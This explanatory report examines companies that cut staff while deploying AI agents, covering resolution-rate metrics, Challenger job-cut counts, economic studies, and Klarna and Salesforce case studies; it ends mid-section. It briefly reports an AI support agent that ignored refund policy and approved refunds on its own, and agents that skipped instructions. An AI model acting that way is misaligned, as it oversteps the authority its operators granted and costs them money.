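# AI agents in production after job cuts: what companies have reported and how reliable the work has been

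## What does it mean to replace staff with AI agents?

An AI agent is software built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text) that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps, such as issuing a refund or changing code. Since 2024, a growing number of companies and public bodies have put agents into customer service, software engineering and internal administration. Many of them also cut staff, froze hiring or ended outsourcing contracts over the same period, and some of their leaders said the agents now did the work.

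"AI replaced the support team" can mean that an agent handles every request the team used to handle. It can also mean that a company ended a call-centre contract, hoping the software could do the work, or that managers expect to hire fewer people next year. Readers need to know which of these happened before they can judge whether the work is still done properly.

### Chatbots, copilots and agents

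Older chatbots follow a script in which a developer has written the questions they can recognise and a reply to each, and they respond to anything else with a phone number. A language model makes the replies far more flexible, but that alone does not make an agent. OpenAI's *Building agents*, a tutorial for developers, says that a system that answers questions is not really an agent unless it also connects to other systems and does things in them. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* adds that the model must control the sequence of steps and recognise when the job is finished. The definition that *ASTELD* (2026) uses to classify agents also requires the software to act without a person approving each step.

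The difference between a chatbot and an agent matters most when something goes wrong. Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffat, who was booking a flight after his grandmother's death, that he could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of getting his ticket. The airline's policy didn't allow this refund after booking, and Air Canada refused to pay until a Canadian tribunal ruled against it, according to TechHQ's *Oh, Air Canada! Airline pays out after AI accident* (2024). The chatbot's wrong answer didn't itself trigger a payment, but an agent following the same mistaken rule, with access to the payment system, would have immediately paid Moffat and everyone else who asked.

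Software engineering has a similar boundary, between copilots and coding agents. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025), a study comparing the two, uses "copilot" for a tool, such as GitHub Copilot, that assists a developer who stays in control. The developer reads each suggestion and accepts or rejects it. A coding agent such as Devin or Claude Code starts from a task description in plain language, runs commands, checks the results and plans what to do next. If a company gives its engineers copilots and then finds it needs fewer engineers, the tool has made people faster but hasn't taken over their jobs in the sense meant in most headlines.

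In practice there is no sharp line between the two kinds. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) grades agents by the role that remains for the person. At the lowest level, the person is an operator who starts or approves every action. Near the top, the person is an approver, whom the agent contacts only about failures and consequential actions. Above that, the person is an observer who can switch the agent off. The paper lists "meaningless approvals" as an unsolved problem at the approver level, where a person can be formally in charge without checking anything.

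Most agents still work under close human supervision, according to the best survey available. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) gathered survey data on 86 systems in production or pilot use and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it took fewer than five. Even agents that dealt with outside customers typically helped an expert, who made the final check of the output. Agents that ran a department alone were rare in 2025, though models have improved a great deal since then and agents probably now do more between human checks.

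### A refund, step by step

*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), a research paper from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), lists refunds among the jobs that businesses already give to agents. In an invented example, a shop sells a pair of boots for £140 on 2 December. It normally accepts returns for 30 days, but over the holidays it extends the period to the end of January. On 9 January the customer writes that the boots do not fit and asks for a refund. A live support system would handle the message roughly like this.

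1. The agent reads the message and classifies it as a refund request for unworn goods. A support worker used to do this reading, and would notice a second complaint in the last line, or a customer in distress.
2. It looks up the order by sending a query to the shop's database. The worker had the same record on screen and could see when a name or an address did not match.
3. It applies the returns policy, which the shop has supplied as written instructions. Thirty days have passed, so an agent that misses the holiday extension will refuse a refund that the shop owes. The worker had been answering questions about the extension since November, and could ask a supervisor about anything doubtful.
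4. It acts, by instructing the payment system to return £140. In many workflows one employee requested a payment and another released it.
5. It logs what it did and closes the case. A team leader used to read a sample of these notes, and the finance department compared refunds with the boots that had come back.
6. If it cannot finish, it escalates: it passes the case to a person. Here the old check was simply the worker's own sense that something was odd.

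Human review means a person checking an agent's action before or after it takes effect, and a company can put it back at any of these points. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) gives a refunds example with the fault in step 3, where an agent does not always take an extended returns policy into account. It advises that someone with appropriate experience regularly review the exchanges with customers. That is sensible, but a periodic review comes after the customer has had the wrong answer. Several of the old checks came before the answer and depended on the worker's memory. Nobody designed them as checks and they appear on no process chart, so a manager can remove the worker and keep every control on the chart without noticing that these checks are gone.

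Escalation ought to fill the gap. OpenAI recommends escalating when the agent fails repeatedly, for instance when it still cannot tell what the customer wants after several attempts, or when an action is risky, such as a large refund. A programmer can write both as fixed limits. *The Stochastic Gap* (Pal and Bhattacharya, 2026) proposes a finer rule that a company can calculate from its own past records. The system escalates if too few earlier cases reached the same situation, if those cases then went in many different directions, or if a lot of money is at stake.

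The agent in the boots example could easily pass all of these tests and still give the wrong answer. An agent that recognised the limits of its own competence would save the customer from this. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* (2026) could send email, run commands and manage files. They carried out sub-tasks on their own but could not reliably recognise those limits.

### What a resolution rate counts

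Companies mostly report an agent's performance as a resolution rate, the share of requests they count as settled by the agent without a person. This rate depends heavily on what they count as settled. Fin, a customer service agent from the software company Intercom, has two kinds of resolution. Its published definitions treat a resolution as confirmed if the customer writes something like "that helped", and as assumed if the customer neither objects nor asks for a person. Zendesk, another vendor, has counted a resolution after 72 hours of silence if an AI evaluation found the bot's response relevant. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* introduces a split between "contained" and "verified" resolutions.

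If the agent wrongly refuses a refund for the boots and the customer gives up, the case is an assumed resolution under Fin's definition. It is a confirmed resolution if the agent pays a refund the shop did not owe and the customer says thank you.

An agent's resolution rate also depends on which conversations are counted. In mid-2026 Fin stopped counting those in which the agent was active but never had the chance to answer, often because the client's own rules sent the topic straight to a person. In Fin's worked example, the agent resolves 250 of 1,000 conversations. The old formula gave 250 ÷ 750, or 33%, and the new one gives 250 ÷ 500, or 50%. The change is defensible because the new rate measures the agent only on questions it received. But the share of all conversations resolved, which is 25% under both formulas, is a better measure of how much human work has gone.

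Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly over repeated use, and how badly it fails when it doesn't. Neither rate measures this. Engineering departments also count major incidents, which are failures that a company ranks in its top severity classes, often labelled Sev 1 or Sev 2, because they disrupt important systems. This count can leave out small errors even when they add up to a lot of harm. Ten thousand wrongly refused refunds spread over a year might never qualify as a major incident, though a bad code change that stops all refunds for an afternoon probably would.

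### How a headcount falls

A headcount cut is any planned reduction in the number of people doing the work. Layoffs get the most attention. Under attrition, nobody loses a job, but the company does not replace people who leave. Redeployment moves people to other work, so one team shrinks while the payroll stays the same. A company can also end an outsourcing contract, which affects workers who were never counted among its staff and whose own employer decides what happens to them.

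A full-time equivalent is a company's estimate of how many full-time workers it would need to do the agent's share of the work. If an agent resolves 12,000 chats a month and a worker averages 600, the company can announce that the agent does the work of 20 people. That figure doesn't measure how many people the company dismissed, which could have been none or 40.

The best-known figure of this kind came from the payments company Klarna. OpenAI, which supplied the model, said Klarna's assistant did "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents" in its first month. "Agents" here means human call-centre workers. In CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers*, the chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that Klarna employed no customer service agents itself. It bought the work from contractors, and now needed a little more than 2,000 of their workers, down from 3,000. Klarna's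 own staff was also shrinking through attrition. A spokesperson told Gizmodo that contractors give such workers new tasks at other companies, which describes how outsourcing usually works but doesn't show what happened to these particular workers. Klarna later redeployed some of its own marketing, engineering and legal staff into customer service, as CX Today's *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* reported.

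Klarna's assistant was handling two-thirds of customer service chats, yet its full-time equivalent of 700 was less than a quarter of the 3,000 agents. Perhaps the software handled the short, easy questions, while people kept the long ones and the work that never came through chat. If so, a company that calculated the full-time equivalent from the average time per chat would overstate the labour saved.

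### Questions to put to each case

Three questions help test a claim that AI agents replaced staff. First, was an agent doing the work in production, meaning in live operation on real customers, records or systems? Pilots, copilots and plans don't count. Second, did the number of people doing that work fall, and by which of the routes above? Third, if both happened, does any evidence beyond timing connect them?

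Most claims are weakest on the last of these. Good evidence would be a record showing that the agent took over the same tasks as the people who left, or that contractor hours fell as the agent's caseload rose. Klarna's contractor figures come close, though we have only the company's word for them. Job cuts that merely match an AI deployment in timing or size are much weaker evidence. After Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time staff, journalists noticed that the company had laid off about that many people in 2022, and some wondered whether AI had taken those jobs. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that none of those people had worked in customer service. There is little reason to doubt him, since the layoffs came roughly two years before the announcement and a change in investor sentiment explains them well enough.

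The fourth question, for failures, is whether the agent, the loss of staff or something else was the cause. Suppose the customer with the boots never gets the £140. The agent may have missed the holiday extension. It may have correctly escalated the case to a queue that now has two people working on it instead of nine. Or somebody may have entered the wrong delivery date in the database, in which case any employee would have made the same mistake. When causes combine, it helps to ask whether the agent's error would have done the same harm if the old staff had still been there to notice it, and whether the smaller staff would have coped without the agent.

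### Where the evidence comes from

Companies publish their successes, and several of them sell the AI products they praise. OpenAI, which publicizes Klarna's experience, is a supplier to Klarna. Salesforce sells customer service agents and uses its own support department as an example of their abilities. Fin bills clients partly by the number of resolutions and also defines what counts as one, though it says the 2026 change to its formula does not affect billing. A seller's figures can be accurate even though the seller chooses which customer to feature and which month to measure.

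Failures mostly become public through leaks, unions, courts and auditors. TechHQ reported that Air Canada's best offer to Moffat before he went to the tribunal was a $200 coupon and a promise to update the chatbot. If he had taken it, hardly anyone would have heard of the case. Insiders who talk about failures tend not to name the companies. According to Digital Today, IBM vice president Suja Viswesan described an AI customer service agent that ignored the refund policy and approved refunds on its own. Without the company's name, outsiders can't find out how much it lost or whether it had cut the staff who might have noticed.

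Independent research has a milder form of the same problem. Pan and colleagues set out to study successful deployments, could interview only teams whose employers allowed it, and acknowledge that their survey probably over-represents their own professional networks. The sources of bad news are selective too. A union has members to defend, a leaker picks the documents, and a court hears only the disputes that someone chose to bring. So the record is probably thinnest on agents that do a routine job adequately and agents that get small things wrong for months. The public learns of those small errors late, if the company finds them at all. Noe Ramos of the software company Agiloft warned Digital Today that autonomous systems sometimes fail quietly and at scale.

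## How many job cuts are attributed to AI, and can the attribution be trusted?

The most widely quoted US figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a Chicago firm that employers hire to help laid-off staff find new jobs. It publishes a monthly count of announced job cuts, and in 2023 it began listing AI as a separate reason for them.

Employers announced 75,321 job cuts in November 2026, 71% more than in October, according to Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026), dated 3 December. They attributed 20,992 of these, or 28%, to AI, according to *US-Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a German summary of the same release. From January to November, they attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, or 21% of all announced cuts. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) gives 214,218 as the total attributed to AI since 2023, so two-thirds of those cuts came in the first eleven months of 2026.

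Over the same eleven months, total announced cuts fell 41% from the year before, to 692,510. More than half of that fall was in government, where federal cuts had raised the 2025 total. Excluding government, cuts fell 15% through August, according to Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *August Challenger Report* (2026). So AI's share grew in a year when employers were announcing fewer cuts overall.

The monthly figures moved a great deal. In the table, the firm's running totals give the figures for January–February and August–October by subtraction.

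| 2026 | All announced cuts | Attributed to AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–February | 156,742 | 12,304 | 8% |
| March | 60,620 | 15,341 | 25% |
| April | 83,387 | 21,490 | 26% |
| May | 97,006 | 38,579 | 40% |
| June | 45,849 | 14,029 | 31% |
| July | 33,429 | 10,970 | 33% |
| August–October | 140,156 | 8,688 | 6% |
| November | 75,321 | 20,992 | 28% |

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report* (2026) noted that May's figure was the highest for any month since tracking began. Technology companies announced most, or nearly most, of that month's AI cuts. AI was the leading reason for job cuts for five months in a row, but restructuring replaced it in August, according to insider.gr's *ΗΠΑ* (2026). The Business Times' *US firms announce fewest October job cuts in three years* (2026) reported that by October, market and economic conditions had become the main reason for the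 year so far. CFi.CN put November's AI figure at more than 16 times October's, so October's must have been about 1,300 at most.

Job cuts attributed to AI fell by more than 95% between May and October. Companies' use of AI can't have fallen nearly that much, and the models were improving throughout. The swing is easier to understand if the count depends on a fairly small number of large announcements, whose timing reflects budgets and investor meetings as well as what the software can do.

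### How the firm makes its count

Challenger, Gray & Christmas counts planned job cuts, which may happen immediately, later, or never if circumstances change. An announced cut can include removing a vacant post or withdrawing an earlier hiring plan, according to the exchange operator CME Group. When a company announces a reduction spread over several years, Challenger records the announced figure.

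Government data on people who had actually lost their jobs was much less alarming. New claims for unemployment benefits fell to 181,000 in the last week of November, the lowest since 1969, according to Marketplace's *First-time claims for unemployment are at historic lows, but layoffs could grow* (2026). Thanksgiving lowered that number somewhat, but even this low weekly total exceeded the number of job cuts employers attributed to AI in eleven months.

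The reason recorded for each cut is the one the employer gave. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) points out that the count is therefore not an independent measure of what caused the cuts. The firm that compiles the count does not visit employers to check whether an AI agent now does the work.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report July 2026* (2026) separates cuts attributed to AI from those labeled "Technological Update (possibly AI)", where the employer blames new technology and only alludes to AI. Visa attributed its 7% reduction to an efficiency drive in which AI would reshape work. The firm counted those cuts under AI, although Visa was describing a change still to come. Montefiore, a hospital system in the Bronx, eliminated 12 nursing posts in utilization review (checking whether a patient's care is necessary and should be covered) after adopting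 software from Datavant. The nurses' union said AI was replacing the nurses, which hospital leaders called misleading. The firm put these cuts in the "possibly AI" category because the hospital hadn't made clear which product it was using.

The "possibly AI" category affects any comparison between years because it contained 20,219 cuts in 2025 but only the 12 Montefiore posts in the first seven months of 2026. Over the same period, the AI category more than doubled. Andy Challenger, the firm's chief revenue officer, says companies have gone from hedging about AI to citing it aggressively, and some of the increase may only reflect this change of wording. CFi.CN reports a 160% rise in AI cuts over the first eleven months of 2025. Adding the "possibly AI" cuts to both years reduces the rise to about 90%, assuming that category stayed small after July. The 90% figure is still large, and it is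 a better guide to how much changed.

### One company's plan to 2030

Until November, most of the companies blaming AI for job cuts were in technology. Andy Challenger said consumer-goods makers and insurers also cited AI that month and tied it to long-term plans, according to Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026). Insurers announced 5,711 cuts, the most his firm has recorded for them in a month. One of them, Allstate, plans to reduce its staff as part of an AI efficiency programme.

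The biggest plan came from Procter & Gamble (P&G), which said it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. That workforce is about 65,000 people, including contractors, according to People Matters' *P&G plans to cut 20-30% of supply-chain workforce as factory automation expands*, so the plan covers 13,000 to 19,500 jobs. All consumer-goods companies announced 16,807 cuts in November, and the total for Ohio, where P&G has its headquarters, rose from 1,380 a year earlier to 15,790. The November count appears to include the whole plan, entered at or near 13,000 jobs.

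It is less clear whether P&G's cuts should be attributed to AI. Andy Challenger told Marketplace that P&G and Allstate had "alluded to, if not explicitly tied" their cuts to AI, which sounds closer to "possibly AI" under his firm's rule. But his comments on consumer-goods makers suggest that the firm included P&G's plan in its AI total. If so, P&G alone accounted for about 60% of November's figure, with cuts it intends to make over four years.

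The technology in P&G's plan is mostly in its factories. The company wants more production lines to run for hours without technicians, and it uses autonomous robots in warehouses and at loading docks. Its first unattended shift began in 2024 at a Gillette plant in Berlin, and the company has had trouble staffing night shifts. A spokesperson said the same programme had been reducing the workforce for several years. Loading-dock robots are a different technology from the agents that answer customers or change code, though the cuts also affect purchasing and planning staff, and a language-model agent could plausibly do part of their work. P&G would also have had a reason to look for savings without AI. Its supply-chain costs are rising and it wants up to $10 billion in productivity savings, according to *P&G Plans To Cut Up To 30% Product Supply Jobs By 2030* (2026).

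### AI as a convenient explanation

Employers have some freedom in choosing what to blame for job cuts. Andy Challenger says that naming AI can win over investors, though it can also put off employees and job applicants. A chief executive who says AI has made the company more efficient sounds like they have a plan, while saying the company hired too many people means admitting a mistake.

Employers had reasons other than AI to cut jobs. In October 2025, when they attributed about 31,000 cuts to AI, Andy Challenger told Fortune (2025) that some industries were also correcting for the pandemic hiring boom, and that weaker spending and rising costs were leading companies to cut back. A year later, he cited energy costs, the war in Iran, higher interest rates and likely increases in health costs, according to TNOnline's *Planos de demissões nos EUA recuam em setembro, mas tecnologia amplia cortes*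 (2026). CBS News' *U.S. layoffs in 2026 are down nearly 40% from last year* (2026) reported that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had just raised interest rates for the first time in three years because energy costs had pushed up inflation.

The firm's list of reasons has no category for over-hiring or interest rates, so cuts made for those reasons have to be recorded under others. Tariffs do have a category, but employers attributed only 331 cuts to them in the first seven months of 2026. In the same period, transportation companies announced 41,748 cuts while facing what the firm described as elevated costs and shifting trade conditions. Employers probably attributed tariff-related cuts to general economic conditions or closures, and the table probably reflects the reasons companies were willing to name. It is possible, but less likely, that tariffs caused almost no job cuts.

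AI can also cause a job cut without doing any of the work. A company that wants more computing power may cut staff to pay for it. Andy Challenger said of April's cuts that, whether or not AI is replacing the jobs, it is replacing the money for them (quoted in CME Group, 2026). The company can then truthfully say that it cut staff because of AI. But unless it also drops the work those people did, its customers and remaining employees will find that nobody is there to do it.

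None of this proves that a particular employer is using AI as a pretext. A company may have hired too many people and also have an agent that does some of their work. The suspicion is strongest when a company cites efficiency only in general terms, or when it changes its explanation, as Amazon did. It is much weaker when the company can say which tasks the agent took over and when. Human Resources Director similarly advises employers that a plan looks like ordinary cost cutting if it doesn't specify the work being redesigned.

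### Job losses that the count misses

Counts of AI job cuts can also be too low. A company that lets its support team shrink by attrition may never announce it, and a company can freeze hiring without a press release, even though the people it would have hired are worse off.

Job losses in outsourced work, like Klarna's, are even harder to track. If an American call-centre operator loses a client to an AI agent and lays people off, it can truthfully give the reason as a lost contract. The firm recorded 40,758 cuts under "Contract Loss" in the first seven months of 2026. Many of these probably had nothing to do with AI, but the category doesn't show which.

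Some employers also have reasons not to cite AI when they cut jobs. Montefiore's new union contract would require the hospital to meet with union leaders if it were replacing workers with AI. Andy Challenger expects companies to word their announcements more carefully as regulation develops. That would make the count of job cuts attributed to AI less informative just as more agents come into use.

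New York State requires employers to give advance notice of large layoffs, and since March 2025 the form has included a question on whether technological innovation or automation was a reason. Press counts in the first months found that no employer had answered yes. Those counts predate the surge of 2026, so they can't show whether the later announcements were sincere. They do suggest that employers are more reluctant to cite automation on a government form than in front of investors. Employers may also read the question narrowly. A manager who cut a team expecting AI to help the remaining staff could honestly answer no.

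### What economists have found

A better test is to compare companies that adopt AI with similar companies that don't. Seyed Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger tried this in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (2025), using résumés and job advertisements covering about 62 million workers at 285,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it had advertised for someone to build generative AI into its operations. From early 2023, the number of junior employees at adopting firms fell relative to other firms, while the number of senior employees kept growing. Junior employment fell mainly because adopters slowed hiring, not because they pushed more people out.

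If that is right, a count of announced layoffs leaves out much of AI's effect. But the firms that advertised for AI specialists in 2023 weren't a random sample. Many of them had probably hired heavily in the years before, and rising interest rates may have hurt them more than other firms. Comparing junior and senior staff within the same firm helps with this problem, but not if companies that need to save money always stop hiring juniors first.

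Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen dealt with company-wide shocks more directly in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025). Using payroll records from ADP, a company that processes wages for many US employers, they compared occupations within the same firm. This removes the effect of a firm cutting back everywhere because it had over-hired. In the study's first version, workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, which include software development and customer service, still had a 13% relative decline in employment, while older workers in the same occupations did not. But "exposed" describes what AI could do in an occupation, and the payroll records don't show whether a given employer had bought any AI tools.

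For *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 Danish workplaces about AI chatbots in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. They found no significant effect on either, and could rule out average effects larger than about 1%. Of the three, this study identified most carefully who was using AI. But it covers an early period and mostly tools that helped workers who stayed in their jobs, so it is a poor guide to what agents did in 2026.

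These results don't necessarily conflict, because chatbots could leave the pay and hours of existing workers unchanged while companies hired fewer beginners. CFi.CN, summarising recent research, similarly reports that AI has not yet caused mass unemployment, but that layoff rates are relatively high at large companies that adopt it and workers early in their careers are more affected. Elena Magrini, an economist at the labour-data company Lightcast, told Human Resources Director in October 2026 that the data did not show AI replacing workers in large numbers. That is good evidence against a sudden collapse in employment, but AI could still have replaced workers in a few hundred support departments while barely changing national figures.

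### Cuts where an agent was already doing the work

A count useful for judging agents' reliability would be narrower than any of these, because it would include only jobs that disappeared after an agent had taken over their tasks in production. Based on its announcement, Visa's cuts would not qualify, since the company said AI "would" reshape the work in the future. Most of P&G's cuts would not qualify either, and none of the cuts a company made to pay for data centres would count.

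So an agent must already have been in place for well under 142,393 of the cuts announced in 2026, though how far under is a guess. The number across the whole economy could be higher than the announcements show, because it would also include contractors and jobs that companies left unfilled. Most of the agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed in 2025 still worked under close supervision, so few companies cutting staff that year are likely to have had software that could take over a whole job. Companies cutting staff in late 2026 are more likely to have had it, because models were much better by then.

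## What happened when companies gave customer service to AI agents?

Customer service is the easiest place to find companies that had AI doing the work before they cut the staff who used to do it. Companies receive huge numbers of support requests, many of them nearly identical, and were counting them long before they had AI. Klarna, Salesforce and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia are among the best-known examples. Each linked a smaller need for support staff to its AI software, and later corrected or qualified what it had said.

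### The 700 people Klarna did not dismiss

In the popular account, Klarna dismissed 700 customer service workers, gave their jobs to AI, regretted it and hired people back. Tech.co's *Klarna Reverses AI Customer Service Overhaul* dates the dismissals to 2022 and says they were "to make way for the new technology". Salesforce, in an article about its own AI agents, says Klarna replaced 700 employees in 2023 and was hiring humans again less than a year later.

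The figure of 700 for Klarna's assistant was a full-time equivalent, not a count of layoffs. Klarna did lay off about 700 people, but in May 2022, before it partnered with OpenAI in 2023 and launched the assistant in February 2024. Fortune (2022) reported that Siemiatkowski told staff the reasons were the war in Ukraine, inflation, volatile markets and a likely recession.

Klarna had taken its own customer service employees off the payroll by transferring their jobs to other companies. Sifted reported that Klarna offered 250 support workers in Germany and Sweden jobs on equal terms at Foundever, an outsourcing company, where they would keep serving Klarna's customers. Anyone who declined would lose their old role. A second round moved staff in ten countries to Foundever or the consultancy Accenture on the same salaries, according to Payments Dive. Outsource Accelerator's *Klarna’s Quiet Second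 Leg* dates the two rounds to August and October 2023. So when Siemiatkowski said in early 2024 that Klarna employed no customer service agents, this had probably been true for only a few months.

The transfers also complicate Klarna's headcount figures, because the transferred jobs still existed at another company. Klarna had 5,527 full-time employees at the end of 2022, 4,352 a year later and 3,422 at the end of 2024, according to Banking Dive's summary of the document Klarna filed to list its shares. In that document, Klarna attributed the reduction to a decision to cut headcount and to "leveraging AI". But the 250 workers in Germany and Sweden would account for about a fifth of the fall in 2023, and the second round of transfers for more of it. Klarna's *Annual Report 2025* gives 2,795 employees for the end of 2025, 49% fewer than three years earlier, plus 354 consultants.

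Siemiatkowski often gives a bigger number. In early 2026 he said the company had shrunk from 7,000 people to 3,000 by using AI, according to Customer Experience Dive. The 700 people laid off in 2022 were 10% of the staff, so 7,000 must be the headcount before those layoffs. About a third of the drop from 7,000 happened before Klarna started working with OpenAI.

From 2023 onwards, attrition probably explains most of the rest. In 2025, 740 employees left, 22% of those employed at the start of the year. The annual report doesn't separate resignations from dismissals, but its totals imply that Klarna hired fewer than 200 people that year. Siemiatkowski expects Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030 without layoffs, because about 20% leave each year (Munis, 2026, *Klarna's CEO agrees with Dario Amodei*). At that rate, Klarna would fall below 2,000 in two years if it replaced nobody,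 so the plan leaves room for a fair amount of hiring.

### How much work the assistant took over

Klarna said its AI assistant handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of the company's chats. The average conversation lasted two minutes, down from 11, and repeat inquiries fell by 25%, according to Fortune (2024).

On a rough check against these figures, 700 workers looks like a fairly modest claim. If a full-time worker puts in 160 hours a month, 700 of them work 112,000 hours, or just under three minutes for each of the 2.3 million conversations. Klarna can't have simply multiplied the number of chats by the old average of 11 minutes, because that would have given more than 2,600 workers. It may have allowed for people handling several chats at once, and for the assistant getting the easy questions. Siemiatkowski said that customers often asked things like "did I pay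 Klarna?"

It is less clear how much of an agent the early assistant was. Siemiatkowski said it resolved customers' issues on its own. Gergely Orosz, who writes about software engineering, tested it in 2024 and found it "underwhelming" because it recited Klarna's documents and quickly passed the conversation to a person. He found that it didn't make things up, and called it basically a filter in front of customer support. That was one person's test, and even a filter could have saved a lot of work if most customers only wanted to know whether a payment had gone through.

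The savings are harder to check. In 2024, Klarna put them at $40 million. Siemiatkowski told CBS News that this was the difference between what Klarna had budgeted for outside customer service that year and what it now expected to pay. A generous budget would have made that figure larger.

Klarna's accounts show that customer service and operations cost $287 million in 2022, $240 million in 2023 and $203 million in 2024. Fintech Takes, a newsletter on financial technology, pointed out that the cost fell more in the year before the assistant launched ($47 million) than in the year after ($37 million). In percentage terms the two falls were almost the same, at 16% and 15%.

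The assistant may still have saved money. The outsourcing and an AI copilot that Klarna's service workers already had may each have produced part of the 2023 saving, and without the assistant, costs might have stopped falling in 2024. But nobody could tell from the accounts alone when the assistant arrived.

By November 2025, Klarna said its AI assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time agents and had saved $60 million. In the same quarter, customer service and operations cost $50 million, up from $42 million a year earlier (Customer Experience Dive, 2025). But Klarna's active users had increased by 32% and these costs by 19%, so it was spending about 10% less per user.

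A year later, Klarna was growing more slowly, and these costs were rising more slowly too. Klarna (2026) reported $54 million for the third quarter of 2026, against $53 million a year before, while active users rose 7%. It had originally reported $50 million for the 2025 quarter, so it seems to have changed what it includes. The $60 million is best read as Klarna's estimate of what it would otherwise have spent. If that estimate is right, the benefit is real, but the total bill has still gone up since 2024. Klarna doesn't mention the assistant in its 2026 results announcement.

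### What "lower quality" referred to

In May 2025, Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". Many people, including Ivanova (2025) in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, took this to mean that chatbots were not as good as humans at some jobs.

He may well have meant that, but he didn't mention AI in that sentence. To fix the problem, he proposed investing in "the quality of the human support", and outsourcing companies provided nearly all of Klarna's human support. Several thousand of their workers were still serving its customers, according to heise online's *After AI offensive*, and Siemiatkowski wanted to replace them with people working directly for Klarna. A company that had chosen its contractors mainly on price could have had a quality problem even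 without a chatbot.

The pilot had two freelance workers when Siemiatkowski announced it, so the new hiring was also much smaller than the headlines suggested. The freelancers could set their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden, and he hoped to recruit some of Klarna's keenest customers. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was "very much still AI-first" and was still not replacing employees who left. In November, Siemiatkowski said he didn't think hiring was the right approach for the company at that point, according to Observer's *Klarna's First Public Earnings Report* (2025).

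In September 2025, it became public that Klarna had moved its own staff to customer service, which is better evidence of a shortage of people. Klarna had first told these staff that their roles were "no longer a priority" and put them in a pool for reassignment, according to employees who spoke to Business Insider. CX Today, which relayed the story, said it was unclear how many were moved. Klarna may have badly needed people to answer customers, but it had also promised to avoid layoffs and may have wanted somewhere to put employees whose jobs it had cut.

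Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Customer Experience Dive that Klarna had "overpivoted" to cutting costs. She said customers complained of generic answers and of an assistant that couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna says satisfaction did not drop after the launch and that customers rate the assistant about as highly as a person. Outsource Accelerator, which promotes outsourcing, says satisfaction fell by 22% but doesn't say where the number comes from, so it is weak evidence.

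Leggett also said that Klarna had laid off service workers who knew the company well. Siemiatkowski said in February 2026 that nobody lost their job, because the outsourcing companies moved the workers to other clients. He may not know whether that is true, since Klarna didn't employ the workers.

Klarna's AI assistant now handles the easy questions, and customers can ask for a person or a callback. Siemiatkowski compares AI support to factory furniture, which is cheap enough for everyone, and human support to a craftsman's work. He calls human support a "VIP experience", but also says that Klarna must offer it to anyone who wants it.

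### Salesforce and the 4,000 support jobs

Salesforce has a more direct interest in the result because the agent on its help site runs on Agentforce, which it sells to other companies. In September 2025 its chief executive, Marc Benioff, said the company had reduced its support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, and many people concluded that AI had replaced 4,000 workers.

Five months later, Salesforce rejected that conclusion. A spokesperson told Bacudo (2026), in *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI*, that the company "did not replace 4,000 roles with AI". Salesforce said it had moved some employees to growing parts of the business and left some posts unfilled, and that the rest of the reduction came from attrition. It also denied that it had reconsidered any of these decisions because the agents were unreliable.

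The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Salesforce's denial concerned layoffs and the word "replace", and the company did not claim that the support team still had 9,000 people. Its own article says the team shrank through attrition and redeployment, and that Agentforce now handles the great majority of the questions that redeployed employees used to answer. Salesforce therefore cut its support headcount while using an agent in production.

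It is much less certain that the agent accounts for a cut of 4,000 jobs. According to Salesforce, Agentforce handled 2.6 million conversations in about a year, now resolves 63% of customers' questions, and gets roughly the same satisfaction scores as people do. At that rate, it would have resolved about 1.6 million conversations, or around 410 a year for each of the 4,000 jobs, which is fewer than two per working day. By comparison, Klarna's launch figures work out at about 39,000 conversations a year for each full-time equivalent.

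Part of the gap must come from the kind of question the agent handles. Salesforce's customers run complicated software, and an engineer may spend half a day on one fault, but an agent is least likely to settle such long cases alone. Some of the people who chat with the agent on the help site would in the past have searched the help articles and never contacted anyone. So the agent probably took over far less than 4,000 people's work, and much of the cut probably had other causes, such as a decision to spend more on sales.

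Salesforce's account of how employees left the team has a similar gap. The company says it redeployed "hundreds" of them. If the team really shrank by 4,000, more than 3,000 other people, over a third of the original team, must have left without being replaced or moved in ways the article doesn't mention. That is a lot of attrition for a restructuring that the company says took months. Benioff's figures may have been loose or covered a longer period than people assumed.

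### Fixed rules around the model

Around the turn of 2026, reports also circulated that Salesforce's executives had lost confidence in language models because the models skipped instructions. Salesforce told Bacudo that its confidence had increased, and that more than 9,500 of its Agentforce deals were in paid production. That figure is evidence that customers are buying the product, but it doesn't measure how often the agents follow instructions.

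The best-known example comes from a home security company that Bacudo calls Vivant (probably Vivint). The company had instructed its agent to send a satisfaction survey after every customer interaction, but the agent sometimes didn't. Salesforce and the company fixed this with what Salesforce calls a deterministic trigger.

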